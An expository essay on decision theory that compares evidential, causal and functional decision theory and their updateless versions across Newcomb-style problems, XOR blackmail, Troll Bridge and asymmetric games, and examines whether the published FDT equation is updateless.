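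The smoking lesion raises a similar question. Barnett prefers intervening on a policy to conditioning on it because being the kind of person who smokes is evidence of the lesion but doesn't cause it. An updateless CDT agent therefore smokes, and an updateless EDT agent abstains if her policy really is evidence of the lesion. But the lesion also influences whether she smokes. If the lesion counted as part of her policy, intervening on the policy would seem to give her control over the lesion, and the causal agent would abstain too. Barnett thinks the lesion isn't part of her policy but concedes that the line between influencing a policy and being part of one looks "worryingly arbitrary".

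### A prediction made before birth

Gibbard and Harper reply to one-boxers that EDT agents also end up poor in transparent Newcomb. Meacham shows that this reply fails if one accepts the Binding Principle. An EDT agent who can bind herself before she looks at the boxes commits to taking only one. Only EDT agents who cannot bind themselves end up poor, and under the principle their poverty doesn't count against EDT.

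The principle does not also excuse CDT agents for ending up poor, because they do so whether or not they can bind themselves. Suppose that in ordinary Newcomb the predictor fills or empties box B before the agent is born. A CDT agent who can bind herself at birth knows that binding can't change what is in the box, so she binds herself to taking both boxes. An EDT agent treats binding herself to taking only box B as evidence that it is full, so she does that instead.

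Updateless CDT and EDT agents disagree here in the same way as in the version of transparent Newcomb where the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's genes.

Meacham considers an evidential agent whose initial credences already include what is in the box. Even if she can bind herself, she takes both boxes, because she was never in an earlier state of ignorance from which one-boxing looked better. He doesn't regard this as a new version of the complaint that EDT agents end up poor, since she never expected that taking one box would make her rich. An earlier standpoint helps an evidential agent by removing information, while it can also help a causal agent by letting her policy causally affect more of the world.

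### Copying the twin

The same thing happens in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an engineer writes an agent's code on Monday and copies it into a second machine on Tuesday, and the two machines play on Wednesday. The agent has known this schedule from the start.

If an updateless CDT agent judges policies from Monday, before the engineer copies her policy, the policy she picks causes her twin's act. She cooperates, because cooperating yields $1,000,000 and defecting yields $1,000. If she judges policies from a point after the copying, her policy can no longer affect what her twin does, so she defects. She observes nothing in between, so her choice changes only because what her policy can cause has changed.

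An updateless EDT agent cooperates in both cases, provided that her policy is still evidence about her twin's. An FDT agent also cooperates in both, because the two machines run the same function no matter when the engineer made the copy.

MacDermott and colleagues assume the later date when they say that updateless CDT agents defect against their twins, because they intervene on the compiled policy, which comes after the shared code. On Barnett's proposal, the shared code could itself be the policy.

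Barnett describes two ways the twins might have come about. In one, a professor writes a precise decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two graduate students each build a machine that runs it. The writing on the whiteboard is the earliest implementation of the policy, so intervening on it changes both machines, and a PCDT agent cooperates. In the other, the professor writes only an instruction to design an agent using your favourite decision theory, and the students independently arrive at the same algorithm. The instruction does not implement any algorithm, so each machine's policy begins with its own designer, and a PCDT agent defects. FDT treats the two cases alike because the machines compute the same function in both.

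Meacham briefly suggests a way to coordinate different agents even if they share no origin. In global cohesive decision theory, the agent evaluates global strategies, each of which assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent, and then does her own part of the best one. This would not make selfish twins cooperate, because a global strategy can treat the twins differently, and the best one for either twin has her defect while the other cooperates.

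So the type of dependence and the degree of updatelessness are only partly independent questions for a causal theorist. An evidential theorist can decide that correlations matter and then choose separately how much information to set aside. But when a causal theorist moves the standpoint back, she changes both what she takes as known and what depends on her choice. If she moves it back far enough, she gets the same verdicts as a believer in logical dependence in every case where the copies share a physical origin that already implements the policy. She can't get them for the two students who worked independently without treating the professor's instruction, or some earlier cause, as something she controls. It is then hard to explain why she doesn't control the smoking lesion.

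### Agents that rewrite themselves

A CDT agent may have good reason to become updateless, even though CDT itself is not an updateless theory. Suppose a program follows CDT, can edit its own code, and expects a predictor to examine it tomorrow before setting up Newcomb's problem. If it turns itself into a one-boxer today, it causes the predictor to fill box B, so CDT recommends the change.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the agent that results. It takes one box if the predictor examined the new code, but both if the predictor examined the old code and inferred from it what the new agent would be like. Arbital places this agent between CDT and UDT because it acts as if it controlled things that are logically correlated with its acts, but only those causally downstream of its creation. Any agents it builds keep the date of its creation as their cutoff.

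The program does better to make itself an agent that takes one box except when a predictor prepared the boxes before the edit, even though always taking one box might seem simpler. Editing its code won't change what those boxes contain, so taking both gains it an extra $1,000 each time.

An EDT agent that rewrites itself has no reason to include this exception. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging Omega makes its prediction on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and Omega tosses the coin on Wednesday. Let q be a CDT agent's credence that Omega predicted it would pay. For the CDT agent, becoming an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × q × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, and becoming one that refuses is worth $50 more, so it becomes one that refuses. For the EDT agent, Tuesday's choice is evidence about Monday's prediction. If Omega is infallible, becoming an agent that pays is worth $4,950 and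 becoming one that refuses is worth nothing, so the EDT agent becomes one that pays.

| | Prediction before rewriting: CDT | Prediction before rewriting: EDT | Prediction after rewriting: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Transparent Newcomb, box B full | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuses | pays | pays |

The table assumes that the agent rewrites itself before it sees the boxes or learns how the coin landed. The EDT entries for earlier predictions also assume that the predictor foresaw the rewriting better than the agent could, so that the rewriting still counts as evidence.

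Once Omega has told a CDT or EDT agent that the coin landed tails, the agent has no reason to turn itself into one that pays for that toss, because it decides how to modify itself using what it knows at the time. An agent that is updateless from the outset, with a prior that gives both outcomes some probability, does not need to have modified itself beforehand in order to pay.

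## Which disagreements come from updatelessness alone?

When FDT's verdict differs from that of EDT or CDT, the cause could be either its view of dependence or its updatelessness. One way to find out is to start from EDT or CDT and change one of these at a time. An EDT or CDT agent who adopts logical dependence but still updates becomes an updateful FDT agent. One who stops updating but keeps her view of dependence becomes an updateless EDT or CDT agent. If only one of these changes produces FDT's verdict, the disagreement comes from that difference. The test doesn't assume that FDT's verdict is correct.

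### Problems where a change in dependence is enough

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating, so only CDT has to change for all three to agree. A CDT agent cooperates if she accepts logical dependence. If she only stops updating, she still defects, unless she judges policies from a point before anyone copied her policy into her twin.

EDT also agrees with FDT in Newcomb's problem, but there either change is enough to make a CDT agent take one box.

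A variant of the Damascus story follows the same pattern. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) takes it from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The man values his life at $1,000, can travel to Aleppo for free, and can pay $1 for a coin whose tosses Death cannot predict. Without the coin he is certain to die. With it he has a 50% chance of surviving, so under EDT and FDT buying it is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, and not buying it is worth nothing. A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed. Whatever his credences about it, at least one city seems to give him a 50% chance or better, worth at least $500, so he declines the coin and dies. He would buy it if he accepted logical dependence, or if he compared policies and Death's prediction was based on his policy.

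### Problems where the agent has to stop updating

In transparent Newcomb, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, EDT and CDT agree, and FDT disagrees with both. An agent who follows either theory reaches FDT's verdict if she compares policies as she would have before seeing her evidence. If she holds fixed what she has seen, accounting for logical dependence doesn't change her verdict. Counterfactual mugging is the clearest example, since even timeless decision theory, which accounts for logical dependence, recommends refusing to pay.

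Yudkowsky and Soares describe another such problem, called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim pays her $1,000. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim who receives the demand and follows EDT or CDT pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Before any demand arrives, a policy of paying costs $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs nothing if the blackmailer always predicts correctly.

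An updateless agent doesn't refuse in every version. If the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay, refusing has an expected cost of $900, which is still less than $1,000. If the chance is 0.11%, it costs $1,100, and the updateless agent pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the second figure as 0.011%, which would make it cheaper to refuse.)

### XOR blackmail

In some problems CDT already agrees with FDT, and an EDT agent can reach the same verdict by changing either answer. One of these is XOR blackmail, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two claims is true. A homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter if and only if exactly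 one of these is true:

- she has no termites and will pay;
- she has termites and will not pay.

The letter explains all this. Suppose that the predictor is infallible and that the chance of termites is 1%.

An EDT agent who has received the letter conditions on it. If she pays, she certainly has no termites, so she loses $1,000. If she refuses, she certainly has them, so she loses $1,000,000. So she pays. The 1% chance of termites doesn't affect her decision, because the letter and her act together settle whether she has them.

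Before the letter arrives, her options look different.

| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | letter, loses $1,000 | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | no letter, loses $0 | letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The policy of paying costs 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 more, and the chance of termites is 1% either way. An updateless EDT agent therefore refuses. (Levinstein and Soares charge the payer $1,000 even when she has termites, which would bring her expected loss to $11,000. But she doesn't get a letter in that case, so she has nothing to pay.)

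A CDT agent also refuses, without being updateless. However likely she thinks termites are after reading the letter, paying won't remove them and will cost her $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she and an FDT agent differ in what they imagine would have happened if they paid. The CDT agent imagines that the letter would still have come and the predictor would have been wrong about her, while the FDT agent imagines that if the house were infested and she were someone who pays, the letter would never have come.

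It is less clear what an EDT agent would do if she switched to logical dependence but kept updating. MacDermott and colleagues expect updateful FDT to disagree with EDT here. The two do disagree if the agent first uses the letter to form a credence about termites, and then holds that credence fixed while comparing acts. But on the usual reading of their formula, E[U | do(D = d), O = o], she first supposes the act, including its logical effect on who gets letters, and then conditions on having received one. If she supposes that she pays, letters go only to people without termites, so on this reading she pays, as she would under EDT. The order of these steps makes no difference in a causal model, where an act cannot affect an earlier observation.

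The tickle defense doesn't help EDT here, because the agent's act remains evidence about termites however well she knows herself. Suppose that before the letter comes, she is 99% sure she is someone who pays. Once it comes, she should be about 99.99% sure that she has no termites, but under EDT she still sends the money.

The predictor doesn't have to be infallible either. If it is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent who has received the letter expects to lose about $1,100 by paying and $500,000 by refusing. She would pay even if the predictor were right only 52% of the time.

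Levinstein and Soares think cases like this show that EDT is fatally flawed. An evidentialist can reply that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 each and those who refuse lose $1,000,000 each. Refusers do better only if we also count people who never receive a letter. The evidentialist compares people who have received the same letter, while her critic compares everyone who would pay on receiving it with everyone who would refuse. This is the disagreement about standpoint again, so the evidentialist is defending updating as much as evidential dependence.

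### Hearing the result before placing the bet

A series of baseball bets gives the same pattern without blackmail. The example comes from *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007), and the blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* gives the payoffs. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Before each game, an agent must bet on one of the teams.

| Bet | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Expected value |
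|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

The Yankees are the better bet. But just before the agent chooses, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win her bet, though not which team will win.

An EDT agent who hears that she will win her bet reasons that a winning bet pays $2 on the Red Sox and only $1 on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she reasons that a losing bet costs $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. Either way, she bets on the Red Sox. In ten typical games she wins once and loses nine times, for a total of $2 − $9 = −$7. A CDT agent who bets on the Yankees every time gets $9 − $2 = $7.

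The CDT agent's result depends on how she deliberates. If she expects to bet on the Yankees and hears that she will lose, she should conclude that the Red Sox will win, so she has a reason to switch. But if she expects to switch, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win. In about one game in ten, she can't settle on a bet, just as the man can't settle on Damascus or Aleppo. She earns the full $7 only if she keeps treating a Yankees win as 90% likely.

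An updateless EDT agent chooses her policy before any announcement. Over ten games, always betting on the Yankees is worth $7 and always betting on the Red Sox −$7, so she bets on the Yankees whatever she hears. Only these two policies let the predictor make exactly one true announcement before every game. For example, if she bet on the Yankees after hearing that she would win and on the Red Sox after hearing that she would lose, neither announcement could be true in a game that the Red Sox win.

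An EDT agent knows before each announcement that it will make her prefer the Red Sox, whatever its content. Arntzenius thinks a rational agent's preferences should not change in ways she can foresee. He proposes that the value an agent now places on an option should equal the value she expects to place on it after learning more. He shows that EDT violates this principle, while CDT satisfies it under fairly general conditions.

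The violation comes from the way EDT uses conditional credences. Let the possible pieces of information be I₁, I₂ and so on. An agent's present credence in an outcome O, conditional on an act A, is

Cr(O | A) = Σ Cr(Iₖ | A) × Cr(O | A and Iₖ)

The conditional credence she expects to have once she has learned which Iₖ is true is

Σ Cr(Iₖ) × Cr(O | A and Iₖ)

An EDT agent's present valuation of an act can differ from the average of her possible later valuations if the act is evidence about what she will learn. If she bets on the Yankees, she is 90% likely to hear that she will win, compared with 10% if she bets on the Red Sox. She counts this in favor of betting on the Yankees before the announcement but not after it. CDT instead uses the agent's unconditional credences about causes outside her control, and her present credence in these equals the average of her possible later credences.

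XOR blackmail works the same way. A payer has a 99% chance of receiving the letter and a refuser has a 1% chance. An EDT agent takes this difference into account when she compares policies, but not after she receives the letter. An updateless agent takes it into account both times.

*Why ain'cha rich?* presents the baseball bets as a case in which followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of another theory. This is awkward for evidentialists who defend one-boxing by pointing out that one-boxers get rich. They can reply that among bettors who hear the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox end up $1 better off than those who bet on the Yankees. But two-boxers defend their choice in Newcomb's problem in the same way, by comparing only agents who face the same contents of box B. An updateless EDT agent avoids this problem because she takes one box and bets on the Yankees.

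### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a case with no outside predictor. John's kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes. After tails, it is red 90% of the time and green otherwise. After heads, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is red too. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John knows that he would make the same choice each time he saw red.

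He now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he does pay, the light he sees may be one that he has already rigged, in which case it tells him less about the coin. His credence in torture is therefore lower conditional on paying. If he gives equal weight to each red flash he might be seeing, it is about 87%. Under EDT he pays, assuming that he cares much more about torture than about a dollar. A CDT or FDT agent keeps the dollar, because paying has no effect on the coin. (The argument depends on how John should update when he doesn't know which round it is, and on one disputed rule for doing so, paying wouldn't lower his credence.)

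Isaacs and Levinstein use the case to support David Lewis's charge that EDT recommends managing the news. They think it supports the charge more strongly than XOR blackmail does, because John tampers with a signal to receive better news. But an updateless EDT agent doesn't pay. She judges her policy before any light flashes, when there is no news to manage and the chance of torture is 50% whether her policy is to pay or not, so paying would only cost her money.

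### What is left between updateless EDT and FDT?

In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Carlsmith asked for a case where updateless EDT and FDT give different verdicts, and Beckstead suggested the smoking lesion. The agent in that problem has made no relevant observation, so updatelessness may seem not to apply. If her policy is evidence of the lesion, an updateless EDT agent abstains and an FDT agent smokes.

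But if the lesion affects her choice by giving her a craving that she can notice, the craving is an observation, and her policy can be to smoke only if she feels it. The lesion affects whether she has the craving, but not how her policy responds to it, so the policy isn't evidence of cancer. If 10% of people have the lesion and smoking is worth $1,000 to them, this policy has an expected gain of $100 and leaves the chance of cancer unchanged. This argument, which is the tickle defense applied to policies, leads an updateless EDT agent to smoke when she feels the craving.

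For the theories to recommend different choices, the lesion has to change the agent's choice without her being able to notice how. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in their formal version by giving her one of two utility functions without letting her know which. They concede that this is contrived and that the problem is unfair to EDT. If everyone around her followed EDT and abstained, smoking would not correlate with the lesion, so the statistics she worries about must come from people who decide differently. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

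As a replacement, they offer XOR blackmail, which an updateless EDT agent handles correctly, and a puzzle in which an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would. If that happens, she will need a $1,000 medical check-up. An EDT agent who is nearly certain that she is disposed to take $1 treats taking $100 as evidence that a ray has struck her, so she takes $1.

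This is a weakness of EDT, but it arises only when the agent is extremely confident that she isn't disposed to take $100. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, she takes $1 only if her credence that she is disposed to take $100 is below about nine in a million. An updateless EDT agent may avoid the mistake, because she conditions on her policy instead of her act. This works if the ray only interferes with carrying out a policy, since having a policy of taking $100 is then no evidence of a ray. If the ray can change the policy itself, the problem remains. She has nothing to forget in either case, so any benefit comes from evaluating a policy instead of an act.

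Troll Bridge is a more serious problem for updateless EDT. A troll will destroy a bridge if the agent crosses it because of unsound reasoning, and otherwise she benefits from crossing. An agent who conditions on crossing may take the act as evidence that her reasoning has gone wrong. In one version, the agent reasons by formal proof. If she could prove that crossing leads to disaster and crossed anyway, her reasoning would be inconsistent, and the troll would destroy the bridge. Löb's theorem lets her turn this conditional argument into an unconditional proof that crossing leads to disaster, so she refuses to cross a safe bridge.

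Variants of FDT often avoid this mistake, as Demski noted. An agent who supposes that her decision function returns "cross", without treating this as evidence about the soundness of her reasoning, can see that crossing is safe. Updatelessness doesn't obviously help an EDT agent, since her doubts come from her beliefs about her own reasoning rather than from her observations. But FDT's success depends on a theory of logical suppositions that nobody has yet worked out.

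Garrabrant suggested why clean cases are so hard to find. He granted that XOR blackmail separates EDT from CDT when both update. To separate their updateless versions, he said, one has to cheat by giving the agent "some weird non-Bayesian epistemics", because an ideal Bayesian can use the tickle defense. An ideal Bayesian knows her own credences and desires, and anything that influences her choice must act through them. Once she has taken them into account, she learns nothing more from her choice about what caused it.

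Garrabrant's claim can't be true of every updateless causal theory, because updateless CDT agents with ordinary beliefs defect against their twins in MacDermott and colleagues' table. The claim is more plausible if the causal agent thinks of herself as an algorithm, so that her choice includes her twin's. It then compares updateless EDT with FDT, and the cases fit it reasonably well, since the smoking lesion requires an agent who doesn't know what she wants and Troll Bridge requires one who doubts her own reasoning.

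Garrabrant did not think this settled the matter, since all real agents have such defects. Demski replied that an ideal of rationality ought to give good advice to real agents. He offered logical inductors as a partial model, because they have rationality guarantees and could run on a large but finite computer. He expected better concepts of this kind to remove the conflict between what is right for ideal agents and what is safe for real ones. If he is right, Troll Bridge shows that the current account of conditioning is unfinished, not that conditioning is the wrong approach.

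### All the verdicts together

A question mark means that the verdict depends on how one fills in the details of the problem or the theory.

| Problem | EDT | CDT | Updateful FDT | Updateless EDT | Updateless CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate | defect? | cooperate |
| Newcomb | one box | two boxes | one box | one box | one box? | one box |
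| Damascus with a coin for sale | buy | don't buy | buy | buy | buy? | buy |
| Transparent Newcomb | two boxes | two boxes | two boxes? | one box | one box? | one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | keep money | keep money | keep money? | pay | pay? | pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | refuse | pay | pay? | pay |
| Mechanical blackmail | pay | pay | pay? | refuse | refuse? | refuse |
| XOR blackmail | pay | refuse | refuse? | refuse | refuse | refuse |
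| Baseball bets | Red Sox | Yankees? | Yankees? | Yankees | Yankees | Yankees |
| John's red light | pay | refuse | refuse? | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Smoking lesion | abstain? | smoke | smoke | abstain? | smoke? | smoke |
| Cosmic ray | $1? | $100 | $100 | $100? | $100 | $100 |
| Troll Bridge | stay off | cross? | cross? | stay off? | cross? | cross? |

Most doubts about updateless CDT concern whether the agent judges policies from a time before the prediction or copying happens. Most doubts about updateful FDT concern whether an agent who supposes a different act should also suppose that she would have observed something different.

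### Which criticisms of EDT apply only if it updates?

Levinstein and Soares use XOR blackmail to reject EDT, but the example counts only against updateful EDT. Their general complaint, that EDT treats spurious correlations as reasons to act, could still apply to an agent who conditions on her policy, though they would need a different example to show it. Isaacs and Levinstein's case also counts only against the updateful form, but they say their target is classic EDT.

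Arntzenius's objection also depends on updating. The preferences he criticises reverse when an agent learns something, and an updateless agent doesn't judge her options again after learning it. The complaint that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in Newcomb's problem depends on updating too. An updateless EDT agent whose policy is to take one box whatever she sees has no use for a blindfold.

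An updateless EDT agent still one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with a twin, so updatelessness does not answer causal theorists who object to those choices. She may also still go wrong in Troll Bridge. If she became updateless to escape XOR blackmail, she must now pay $100 in counterfactual mugging. She could have escaped XOR blackmail by adopting CDT instead. She would then keep the $100 but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

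## Is functional decision theory, as published, updateless?

MacDermott and colleagues class FDT as updateless, but people who worked alongside its inventors have disagreed about whether it has to be. Most of this can be settled from the equation that defines FDT, in which the agent doesn't condition on what she observes. But she chooses a single act for the observation she has made, not a whole policy, and this can cost her money.

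### The published equation

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT as follows:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(F(P, G, x) = a)]

- P is the agent's probability distribution. It covers ordinary facts and also the outputs of mathematical functions.
- G is a graph of what depends on what, logically as well as causally.
- x is what she has observed.
- a stands for an available act, and argmaxₐ picks the act that makes the expression after it largest.
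- V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value.
- F(P, G, x) is a variable in her model of the world. It stands for the output of her own decision function when its inputs are P, G and x. (The paper writes it as FDT with the inputs underlined.)
- do( ) marks an intervention, here on that variable.

The left side of the equation is the act she takes, while F is only her representation of that act. She can reason about F without knowing its value, just as someone can reason about the billionth digit of pi. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the self-reference is not a problem, because a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

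In "Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality", the equation for CDT conditions on the observation, OBS = x, so a CDT agent considers only possibilities in which she has observed x. In the equation for FDT, x appears only in the name of the variable that the agent sets. It determines which output she varies, but it doesn't rule out any possibilities. When an FDT agent in Parfit's hitchhiker reaches the city, she varies her response to arriving there and still gives weight to the possibility that the driver left her in the desert.

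*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a forum post, says it is a little unclear whether this makes FDT fully updateless. The FDT paper begins with a general formula for expected utility, shared by all three theories, in which the probability of each outcome depends on x, but the formula doesn't specify how. An EDT agent conditions on x, while an FDT agent uses x to select the variable she intervenes on.

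In its treatment of transparent Newcomb, the paper writes the expected value as E[V | do(F(P, G, full) = a), OBS = full], which conditions on the full box. Taken literally, this would have an FDT agent take both boxes, as a CDT agent does. But the term "OBS = full" is evidently a slip, because the sums that follow match the paper's definition of FDT. They include the 1% chance that a one-boxer finds box B empty, which an agent who had conditioned on a full box would exclude.

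The discussion of mechanical blackmail is also hard to reconcile with updating. If a blackmailer mistakenly targets an agent who refuses to pay, the agent loses $1,000,000 when paying would have cost her $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this loss and write that she should take the act with the best hypothetical, even if that means "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations".

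The equation leaves open how much the agent has already learned when she arrives at P. Yudkowsky and Soares never discuss counterfactual mugging, but their equation applies to it. The agent pays if P gives heads a probability of one half and the news of tails goes into x, but she refuses if she has already updated P on the news, so that heads has a probability of zero. The first reading fits the paper better, because whatever the agent sees goes into x in each of its worked problems. Still, she is updateless only relative to the P she starts with, and the paper allows an agent's model of the world to reflect her observations so far.

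It is also unclear whether the results of an agent's calculations belong in P. Yudkowsky and Soares want P to include a variable for 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336, so P must already reflect some arithmetic. But if an agent works out a digit of pi and adds the result to P, she will refuse to pay when Omega bases its offer on that digit. The published theory is therefore updateless about observations, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should update on mathematical results.

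### One output at a time

Suppose an engineer makes two copies of an agent and labels them 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own label and presses button A or button B, without communicating with the other. If they press different buttons, each gets $100. Otherwise they get nothing.

Under the published equation, copy 1 varies the output of her decision function for label 1 and holds its output for label 2 fixed. Let r be her credence that the function returns A for label 2. Pressing A is worth $100 × (1 − r), and pressing B $100 × r. If r is one half, the two are tied. Copy 2 faces the same tie, so if they both break ties alphabetically, both press A and get nothing. If each thinks the other is more likely to press A, both press B and again get nothing. They succeed if both already expect copy 1 to press A and copy 2 to press B, but the equation gives them no reason to expect this.

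An agent who chooses a whole policy has four to compare.

| Act for label 1 | Act for label 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $100 |
| B | A | $100 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best, but the tie is harmless. The copies run the same calculation and break the tie the same way, so each does her part of the same policy.

This is the problem that led Dai to replace UDT 1.0, which picks an output for the input received, with UDT 1.1, which picks a policy. The same change to FDT gives

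argmax over π of E[V | do(F(P, G) = π)]

where π is a policy. MacDermott and colleagues use this second formula for FDT, so the theory in their table is not quite the one that the paper's own equation defines.

Yudkowsky and Soares knew about the difference. They write in a footnote, "In the authors' preferred formalization of FDT, agents actually iterate over *policies*". In a second footnote, they repeat this and explain that they left policies out to keep the exposition simple, since as far as they could tell, the choice mattered only in problems with several agents. *Cheating Death in Damascus* mentions only that its authors' favored version differs from CDT in a few further ways, without naming them.

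Some readers found the footnotes inadequate. In *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, a forum thread, one commenter calls the published theory a downgrade from UDT 1.1 and argues that a single agent can also need to choose between policies. The second copy could be replaced by a predictor who works out which button the agent would have pressed had she seen the other label, and pays her $100 if it differs from the one she pressed. She again has four policies to compare, and choosing one output at a time can fail in the same way.

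In the labels game, the copies fail because their beliefs about each other are wrong or evenly balanced. Another commenter in the thread describes a problem where an agent can get stuck even though she knows exactly how she behaves. She will learn whether some quantity is 0 or 1 and then take act 0 or act 1. A predictor who knows her code estimates two probabilities: a, that she takes act 1 after learning "0", and b, that she takes act 1 after learning "1". Her utility is a − 100(a − b)², so she gets 1 if she always takes act 1 and 0 if she always takes act 0. Suppose she always takes act 0, knows this, and can't randomize. Changing only her response to "0" would give her 1 − 100 = −99, and changing only her response to "1" would give her −100. So she changes neither, although changing both would give her 1.

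Soares replied in the thread that every case he knew of where an agent needs to choose a policy involves "some sort of multi-agent coordination". Whether the two predictor cases count depends partly on what that phrase means. Each has only one chooser, but the predictor works out what her function returns for an input she hasn't received, so she still has to coordinate with another use of her own function.

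Soares also said that he and others used to credit policy selection with much that actually comes from not updating. In 2015, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* presented policy selection and logical counterfactuals as the two recent insights that pointed beyond standard decision theory. But an FDT agent can resist mechanical blackmail without choosing a policy. She can choose only her response to the letter, as long as she takes into account the possibility that no letter arrives.

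### The guard and the inmate

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* gives an example that looks more damaging. An agent and her exact clone play a prisoner's dilemma in which one of them, picked at random, is the guard and the other is the inmate. Each learns her own role before choosing. In the table, the inmate's payoff comes first.

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
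| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The post argues that FDT agents defect. The guard varies her function's output for "guard", which doesn't affect its output for "inmate". Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so they end up with −1 and 0 when they could have had 3 and 4. An agent who saw the game coming would want to stop following FDT and become someone who cooperates in both roles, because that would raise her expected payoff from −0.5 to 3.5. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise CDT for advising agents to abandon CDT, so the same criticism would apply to FDT. A commenter pointed out their footnote about policies, and the post's author agreed that their preferred version of FDT seems to avoid the problem.

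But an agent who has not updated on her role cooperates even if she chooses one output at a time, so choosing a policy isn't really what solves the problem. Defecting is better for the guard only if she counts nothing but the guard's payoff, which means that she has already updated on her role. Suppose that she hasn't, and gives each role a probability of one half. If the inmate cooperates, having the guard cooperate lowers her payoff by 2 if she is the guard and raises it by 8 if she is the inmate, because her clone is then the guard. The average gain is 3. If the inmate defects, the loss is 4 and the gain is 6, for an average gain of 1. Cooperation is better in both cases, and the calculation for the inmate's output gives the same average gains.

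Conversely, choosing a policy doesn't help an agent who has updated. If she counts only the guard's payoff, she prefers the policy in which the guard defects and the inmate cooperates, which gives the guard 6. The inmate prefers the reverse. Each follows the policy she prefers, so both defect.

| | Chooses one output | Chooses a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Has updated on her role | defects | defects |
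| Has not updated on her role | cooperates | cooperates |

The example therefore supports Soares's remark that much depends on not updating. The post assumes that FDT is updateless, but its conclusion requires an agent who has taken her role as given. Another forum post, *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, helps explain why updating on the role makes such a difference. It shows that when all the players in a game have the same utility function, they get the highest expected utility they can if everyone follows UDT, so nobody gains by switching to something else. That post notes that the prisoner's dilemma is not such a game. But the clones' interests differ only once they learn their roles, because before then each policy has the same expected payoff for both of them.

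Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how an FDT agent should treat such a role, because the twins in their twin dilemma have the same information. If her utility is "what I get" and she doesn't condition on which player she is, she cooperates under their equation. If she first replaces "what I get" with "what the guard gets", she has updated while setting up the problem.

### What the authors intended

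MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced *Cheating Death in Damascus*, gives the earliest statement of intent. It describes FDT as a generalization of Dai's UDT and as a successor to timeless decision theory, which "made the mistake of conditioning on observations". MIRI is unlikely to have written this if it thought FDT agents could make the same mistake.

In the 2021 *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski described FDT as an overarching framework for decision theories in MIRI's style, which "may or may not be updateless". He said that he had sometimes thought updatelessness was doomed, and that people who think so must find another way to justify paying in counterfactual mugging. Someone could want an agent to pay, and so share MIRI's general approach, without accepting updatelessness as a principle.

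This confused Carlsmith, who had been treating FDT as "updateless CDT". As he remembered the paper, its agents pay in counterfactual mugging and reason with interventions on graphs, so he thought it had taken a position on both updating and conditionals. Garrabrant thought the paper was mostly about identifying with one's algorithm, and said it might or might not take a position on either.

Bensinger agreed with Demski that FDT was an umbrella term, but he didn't think it was meant to cover timeless decision theory. He believed the intent was "yes algorithm, yes updateless, agnostic about counterfactuals-vs-conditionals". The paper used interventions because these would be easier to explain to philosophers, and he thought it had failed to make clear that evidential versions were also allowed.

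The paper supports him on this, though only in a footnote. According to the footnote, some functional decision theorists hope for an evidential version in which the agent conditions on her function having a certain output. The obstacle is that nobody has defined probabilities conditional on false statements of logic.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Demski was describing how researchers had come to use the name, while Bensinger was describing what it was intended to mean in the paper. Bensinger did not help write the paper and was speaking four years later, but his account of updating agrees with the 2017 announcement and the equation.

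Carlsmith's label is accurate if the intervention covers logical effects as well as causal ones. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a forum post from 2022, similarly refers to "causal variants" of UDT and FDT, which people generally expect to cooperate with a twin. But MacDermott and colleagues' updateless CDT agents defect against their twins, so a reader who takes "updateless CDT" in that sense will wrongly expect FDT to defect too.

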